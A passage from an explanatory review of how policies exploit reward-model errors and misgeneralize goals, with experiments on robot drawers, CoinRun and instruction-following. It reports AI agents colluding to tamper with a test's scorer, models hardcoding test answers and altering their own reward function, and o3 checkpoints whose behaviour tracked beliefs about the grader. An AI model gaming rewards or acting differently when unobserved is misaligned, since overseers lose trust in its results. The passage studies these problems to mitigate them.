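Stronger optimization makes small differences between the top scores matter more. The next table uses a lower β and also includes a hypothetical case in which the reward model gives 0.80 to the wrong drawer and 0.75 to success.

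| β | Success and wrong drawer, correct order | Success and wrong drawer, scores swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% and 25% | 31% and 28% |
| 0.1 | 66% and 33% | 42% and 57% |
| 0.02 | 94% and 6% | 9% and 91% |

Very strong optimization eventually removes most of the wrong-drawer failures if the scores are in the correct order, but if they are swapped, success rises at first and then collapses, much as in Gao and colleagues' curve. *CriticHack* reports this collapse in a more restricted experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences that the policy turned into movements. In one run with Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

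The calculation also shows that the same error in a frozen reward model can harm a weak policy and leave a strong one almost unaffected. Suppose a better policy already succeeds 90% of the time, opens the wrong drawer 5% of the time and fails in other ways 5% of the time. Its average score is 0.77. A wrong-drawer failure now scores slightly below that average, so training with β = 0.5 lowers its frequency from 5% to 4.7%.

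The formula only shifts probability among things the policy already does, whereas training can create new behaviour. It was still a good guide to the drawer experiment. When Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's attempts, success rose by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The average increases across all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

### A prediction before training, and a repair

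It is easy to fit an explanation to results already known, so Luo and colleagues made predictions for a second task before training. A robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, ignoring its colour. A wrong stack therefore took the place of a correct one, so it was more relevant to compare wrong stacks with correct stacks than with all attempts.

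Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used a cube from the second position, even when it was the wrong cube. The researchers predicted that training would make the policy stack the wrong cube more often if a near-red decoy was always in that position, but not if the red cube was always there. They also expected no increase when the red cube was in the first position and the decoy was sometimes blue, because Robometer easily distinguished blue from red.

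| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, red cube second | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Red cube first, near-red or blue decoy second | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. Training on the same reward model raised success to 88% and 84% in the two harmless arrangements, where the model's preference for one position happened to favour the correct cube.

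The repair removes credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the video frames again, and has Robometer score the new frames. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer unmoved, so the attempt appears to have achieved nothing. No one has to label the outcome or retrain the reward model.

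Training on these scores raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same changes as training on the simulator's signal produced. In the arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, training on the scores eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

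Two control experiments help explain why this worked. Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not fix the problem. Withholding reward whenever an unnamed object moved was too strict for the drawers, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre. Training with that rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair needs a simulator and a list of the objects that matter. It also can't catch every error. If the robot put the right mug on the wrong shelf, for example, restoring the other objects wouldn't move the mug.

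### Interfering with the scorer

In all these cases, the policy changed its own behaviour and left the reward model unaltered. For example, opening the wrong drawer raised the score that Robometer gave. An agent with access to a computer might instead change the scorer, its input records or its reported result.

Gao and colleagues considered whether a policy might actively manipulate its reward model, but thought the language models of 2022 were not capable of it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July 2026 OpenAI agents worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the automated scorer of a cybersecurity test.

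Better training data can correct a reward model that gives credit for the wrong drawer, but it won't stop an agent from editing the scorer's files. Preventing that takes ordinary computer security, such as running the scorer where agents can't reach it and keeping records they can't change. This matters more when many agents share one scorer, because a single break-in could affect all their scores.

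### What might reduce the problem

Stopping early helps when the true score has a clear peak, but the policies in *CriticHack* showed no such peak. In one set of runs, success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points at four successive checkpoints, and wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points. Stopping sooner would have reduced successes as well as wrong-object failures.

Another option is to combine several reward models by using the lowest of their scores, or by subtracting a penalty when they disagree, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes. If three models score a strange attempt 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, the lowest score is 0.2, so one model's mistake has little effect. But if all three make the same mistake and score a wrong-drawer failure 0.75, 0.74 and 0.76, the lowest score is still 0.74.

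In tests on language models, combining reward models reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), earlier experiments found that cautious combinations substantially reduced overoptimization, especially with noisy labels. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that reward models with different pretraining worked better together than models that differed only in their later training. But some kinds of exploitation remained because all the models made similar errors. Averaging five networks worked well in McKinney and colleagues' two-room world, where the networks' errors were probably more independent.

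The robot results suggest that even reward models from different teams may be too similar for combining them to help. On the starting policy's drawer attempts, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, and RoboReward gave them 0.95. Averaging the two models' scores would give these failures 0.78, compared with 0.56 for all attempts. By *CriticHack*'s rule, training on the combined score should still make the robot open the wrong drawer more often, though nobody seems to have tried it.

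Fresh labels deal with the errors more directly. If people label new behaviour and engineers retrain the reward model in k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning becomes

gain = d(a − b × log d + b × log k)

With a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 10, one round gives a gain of 3.1, four rounds give 7.3 and eight give 9.3. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, but they may not. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that refreshing a reward model reduces overoptimization only under particular choices of updates and data.

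*CriticHack* shows how much a few relevant labels can help. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier for the drawer task on 384 labelled attempts, most of them from policies in earlier experiments. Some attempts came from policies trained on learned rewards. From the second starting policy, training on Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Training on the classifier raised success by 15.8 points and did not increase wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's gave no further benefit.

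That last result weakens the case for a shared reward model on this task, since a small classifier made for one job did better alone. But collecting 384 labels for every task would be a lot of work for a robot with hundreds of tasks. A shared model may have an advantage here because correcting an error once could protect every policy trained on the model later. This is also an inference, and the correction might introduce new errors elsewhere.

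Checking the reward model before training needs fewer labels. The engineer runs the new policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compares the reward model's average scores for each group. If wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they would replace, training will probably make them more common. This check correctly predicted the result in all nine main studies in *CriticHack*, and seven of those predictions came before training. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

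The check also works on real video. On the physical robot, Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all of that policy's attempts. But the engineer has to know which kind of failure to look for, and the policy may discover others during training. The engineer also has to repeat the check for every new policy, because the result depends on what that policy usually does. In the more restricted experiments with Robometer and the drawers, this comparison of average scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the later change in wrong-object failures, while Robometer's accuracy at telling successes from wrong-object failures had a correlation of only 0.10.

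The remaining option is to use the reward model for less demanding tasks than training. Liang and colleagues suggest using it first to select attempts and filter data, and last for full policy training. Their benchmark supports this order because the best models compared finished attempts well but tracked setbacks poorly.

Ranking is not automatically safe, though. Suppose a robot with the starting percentages in the example makes five attempts, and the reward model always ranks success first, the wrong drawer second and other failures last. The top-ranked attempt is a success 61% of the time and a wrong-drawer failure 24% of the time, up from 14%, because some groups of five contain no success. If the reward model can't tell success from the wrong drawer at all, the figures are 46% and 38%. Training the policy on these picks would teach it some of the same mistake. A person could remove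 the wrong-drawer attempts before training by watching only the top-ranked video from each group of five.

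## Policies that ignore the intent model

A robot can open the wrong drawer because its intent model is wrong or because its policy ignores a correct one. In the first case, the reward model scores the wrong drawer highly, and the policy does what it was trained to do. The second case happens in two ways. If the intent model is used only during training, the policy may learn a different goal that earned the same reward in training, and keep pursuing it when conditions change. If the intent model outputs instructions while the robot works, the policy may act on the scene alone and ignore them.

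### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal, is called *goal misgeneralization*.

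The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "run right" lead to the same actions in every training level and so earn the same reward. Which one the network learns depends on its own tendencies. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. An agent that always ran right and missed the coin in half of those levels would lose only 1% of its average reward.

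*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this problem from *specification gaming*, in which the reward is wrong. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is right but fits more than one goal. The definition also requires that the system could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, for example after brief retraining, so plain incompetence doesn't count. The first three examples in the table come from Langosco and colleagues and the last from Shah and colleagues.

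| Training | Change | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese, always in a maze's top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Reach a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Open chests, with keys scarce | Keys plentiful | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |
| Collect apples and avoid monsters for 25 steps | Episodes of 200 steps | Kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone |

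Another example from Shah and colleagues gives more reason to doubt that a policy will correct itself. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and in training a partner often showed it the right order. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Yet the agent received its past reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. A policy may therefore ignore a correct score if it never had to rely on that score in training.

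Language models can make similar mistakes without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of sums with two unknowns, in which the computer asks for the missing values and then answers. Given 6 + 2, Gopher output "What's 6?"

These experiments don't show how common the problem is, since the researchers designed many of them to produce it. The most obvious remedy is more varied training data. In Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But designers who rely on variety have to guess in advance which features will change. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy, in which an agent kept learning in the changed levels without any reward information and came to pursue the coin.

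A separate model that evaluates the policy can share its mistake if both learned from the same levels. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with a *critic*, a network that estimates the future return from each state and guides the policy's updates. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference.

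When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it ran through all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to go right rather than to follow the critic, which had learned to value the wall. They point out that such a mismatch could cause trouble even if the critic had learned the true values.

An intent model with broader training would give a low score to an attempt that ran past the coin. This is a good reason to keep the model after training, since it could raise an alarm or supply rewards for retraining. Retraining may recover only part of the lost success, though, as happened with AGILE when some blocks became immovable.

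### Reward as a shaping signal

Goal misgeneralization is less surprising if, as Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target*, reward changes a policy without becoming its goal. An action's score determines how much training raises or lowers its probability, but the policy doesn't have to represent the score itself.

In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot later works out that the button causes these changes, it still has no obvious motive to press the button itself, because training strengthened its concern with trash, not with the button. Turner concludes that designers should ask what behaviour a reward will build instead of looking for a reward that is safe to maximize.

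One objection is that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that correlates with reward in training. If the goal is always the only red object, training also favours policies that seek red objects. CoinRun is an example of this.

A second objection is that the essay's argument applies only to some algorithms. A 2023 note on the essay limits it to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the environment. A forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, cites the writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest example is a system that searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. The distinction may not always hold, because a policy trained by a direct method could learn to do this search internally.

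Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen reasoning about reward from the beginning. Turner accepts this in a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still maintains that models that hardcode test answers are finding unintended solutions rather than pursuing the score for its own sake. He cites an experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. One reader replied that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to want to "solve the task," and that what they count as the task is closer to the reward than to what people intended.

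Newer evidence favours the reader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite. The other set reverses the two. The measure is

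grader gap = rate of the style when the grader rewards it − rate when the grader rewards its opposite

If one copy uses the style 70% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. If the copies had merely picked up the style from reading about it, there would be no gap, because both sets of documents discuss both styles.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive checkpoints from a training run of o3 that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed fairly flat. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early one's did. In one test, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found it couldn't finish the task without it. To check the method, the researchers measured a version of gpt-oss-120b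 trained to exploit its rewards. Its gap on one style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These results show that a language model can learn to seek high scores from its grader instead of pursuing the intent the grader is meant to represent. They don't show that the models value reward for its own sake, since a model might seek high scores for some other purpose. A policy that seeks high scores would look obedient while it believed the intent model was scoring it, and could behave differently once it believed the scoring had stopped.

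### When the scene gives the task away

A policy can receive instructions from an intent model at run time and still ignore them. Suppose a tray always holds a white mug and a brown mug, and every demonstration in that scene comes with the instruction to lift the white one. A policy that ignores the instruction can predict these demonstrations as well as one that reads it, so the training loss doesn't favour reading it. If half the demonstrations lift the brown mug instead, as instructed, a policy that ignores the instruction can do no better than give each mug a probability of 50%. Its average loss on that choice is ln 2, or about 0.69, which a policy that reads the instruction can reduce to zero.

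Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, studied this problem in *world action models*, robot policies that predict both how a video of the scene will continue and what to do. On LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives new instructions in familiar scenes, one such model, OpenWAM, did the new task 5.1% of the time and the task it had originally learned in that scene 80.9% of the time. The problem isn't limited to world action models. π0.5, a vision-language-action model, did the new task 13.2% of the time and the original task 60.9% of the time.

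As a direct remedy, the researchers first built RoboTwin-IF, a collection of simulated scenes that pairs each starting state with several instructions and a demonstration of each. Training on it raised OpenWAM's success in new scenes from 11% to 48%. But this approach requires recreating each starting state and recording more demonstrations, which is often impossible with published robot data.

They then compared the insides of the two versions of the model using *linear probes*. Each probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers that represent a patch of the image, here to predict whether the patch belonged to the object named in the instruction. Averaged over the network, the probes were right 51.5% of the time for the original model, close to guessing, and 77.5% for the version that followed instructions.

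Their cheaper method, linear-decodability supervision (LDS), trains for this property directly:

1. Take the first frame of an existing recording, write a different instruction for it, and mark where the named object or destination is.
2. Attach a small linear layer at three depths of the network. Each layer predicts which parts of the image belong to the target.
3. Train on the usual loss for the original demonstrations plus 0.25 times the error of these predictions.
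4. Remove the added layers before using the robot.

The new instructions need no new demonstrations. The table shows results on LIBERO-CF before and after LDS.

| Model | Did the instructed task | Did the originally learned task instead | Success on the original benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5% → 74.6% | 60.5% → 12.3% | 96.0% → 96.8% |
| OpenWAM | 5.1% → 65.1% | 80.9% → 11.4% | 94.0% → 89.2% |
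| LingBot-VA | 12.3% → 29.8% | 48.1% → 28.9% | 89.0% → 88.2% |

Ji and colleagues explain the gains as a contest between the instruction and habit. They isolated the instruction's effect by comparing the network's representations of two objects, x_A and x_B, under both instructions:

instruction signal = ½ [(x_A − x_B when told A) − (x_A − x_B when told B)]

The objects' appearance and the model's habitual preference are the same under both instructions, so they cancel, leaving the signal from the instruction. Adding 32 times this signal to the instructed object's representation raised OpenWAM's success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0% without any training. The original model therefore represented the instruction, but too weakly to affect its choice. At one layer, LDS made the signal about four times as strong and slightly weakened the part of the representation that doesn't depend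 on the instruction.

The method also worked on a real two-armed robot, though with only ten trials per task. All the demonstrations showed the robot pressing a red button. Two of the three models never succeeded when asked to press a green or blue button, and the third succeeded 40% of the time. After LDS, all three succeeded every time.

Scenes without added labels were harder. On LIBERO-CF, InternW0-Δ reached 67.7% in these scenes and OpenWAM 49.6%, and on a second benchmark they reached 45.8% and 39.2%. Policies can also lose some skill when they follow instructions more closely. In RoboTwin-IF's placement tasks, LDS made LingBot-VA choose the right destination slightly more often, but the rate of proper grasps fell from 95% to 64%, and overall success fell slightly.

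### A controller that waits for instructions

A designer can also train the acting part to take instructions from the start. Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, do this in a system called Instruct-to-Act. A general-purpose VLM watches a game and writes short instructions, and a much smaller controller turns them into moves. The controller learns as follows:

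1. It plays without instructions, and the system stores what it does.
2. A VLM looks at short stretches of this play, covering half of it, and writes an instruction that fits each one, such as "Mine stone blocks with a wooden pickaxe."
3. The controller learns to repeat those actions when it receives that instruction, by reducing −log p(action given state and instruction). It also learns to signal when it has finished.
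4. The other half of the play has no instructions, so the controller also learns to act alone, guided by the game's reward.

The table compares the full system with each part alone, using GPT-4o as the VLM. Each game has its own scale.

| Game | Controller alone | GPT-4o choosing the moves | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 809 | 670 | 891 |
| Minecraft, finding a diamond | 8.2 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
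| Crafter | 12.6 | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| DeepMind Lab | 67 | 56 | 76 |
| Overcooked | 170.2 | 180.4 | 193.2 |
| Pico Park | 30.7 | 50.3 | 70.1 |
| MindCraft | 40.0 | 50.2 | 70.2 |

The planner and controller together scored highest every time, but game scores are a poor measure of whether the controller follows instructions. In Atari, the controller alone got 91% of the combined score without any instructions. A Minecraft experiment with a different VLM as planner gives better evidence that the controller uses its instructions. A controller trained on meaningful instructions scored 11.1, whereas one trained on random strings scored 8.3, about the same as one trained without instructions.

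Tang and colleagues also directly measured how often the controller followed instructions. One of them watched it respond to 200 new instructions for each combination of three games and three planners, and judged that it carried out 86% to 97% of them. GPT-5.5 agreed with 93% of these judgements. However, a planner's instructions are usually sensible, so a good controller might have done the same things without them. The figures would be more informative alongside the rate at which the controller did those things without instructions. The training also doesn't ensure that similar scenes come with different instructions, so the shortcut that Ji and colleagues found could still arise.

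By default, the controller keeps acting when it has no instruction. An optional strict mode blocks every action unless there is a valid instruction that the controller hasn't yet completed. This guarantees that the controller won't carry on by itself after its planner has crashed or finished.

Strict mode does not guarantee that the action carries out the instruction. A robot told to lift the brown mug could lift the white one without breaking the rule. The controller also determines when it has finished, so it could stop too early or continue too long. Doing nothing can be unsafe, for example when a robot is halfway through handing someone a hot drink. It could also be slow. In Minecraft, the next instruction arrived about 51 steps after the controller signalled that it had finished, and in strict mode the controller would presumably be idle for those steps. Tang and colleagues report no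 results for this mode.

### Swapping the instruction

A success rate can't show whether the intent model or the policy caused a failure. Suppose one planner gives the right instruction 90% of the time to a controller that follows instructions half the time, and another gives the right instruction half the time to a controller that follows instructions 90% of the time. If the robot succeeds only when the instruction is right and the controller follows it, and the errors are independent, both systems succeed 45% of the time, but the first needs a better controller and the second a better planner. In Tang and colleagues' review of 100 failures in Overcooked, most came from the planners, which had given two agents nearly the same job in 96 cases. Only three failures involved a controller that didn't follow its instruction.

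Engineers therefore have to measure the intent model's accuracy and the policy's obedience separately. For obedience, they can fix the scene and change only the instruction, as RoboTwin-IF does. With the two mugs on the tray, the measure could be

obedience = P(reaches for white when told white) − P(reaches for white when told brown)

A robot that always lifts the white mug succeeds in half of the trials but scores 0. A robot that always reaches for the correct mug but drops it half the time has the same success rate and scores 1.

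The two trials should start from the same state, including the robot's position, and the instructions should differ in one detail. Engineers should repeat each pair with several random seeds and include instructions that go against what the robot learned to do in that scene. They should also check every attempt against both goals, to distinguish a robot that did the other task from one that did nothing. When Ji and colleagues validated their demonstrations, a program tested for every goal available in the scene and rejected attempts in which an object the goal didn't mention had moved more than 4 millimetres.

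The same recordings can test whether a reward model tells the two instructions apart, which current robot reward models often fail to do. If the intent model writes the instructions, a person can check them against the task without running the robot.

If an intent model is used only to train a policy, engineers can't test the policy by swapping its instruction, because it doesn't take one. They have to change the environment instead, for example by moving the coin in CoinRun away from the end of the level, where it always was during training. They then have to repeat the test for every other feature they can think of that always accompanied the reward.
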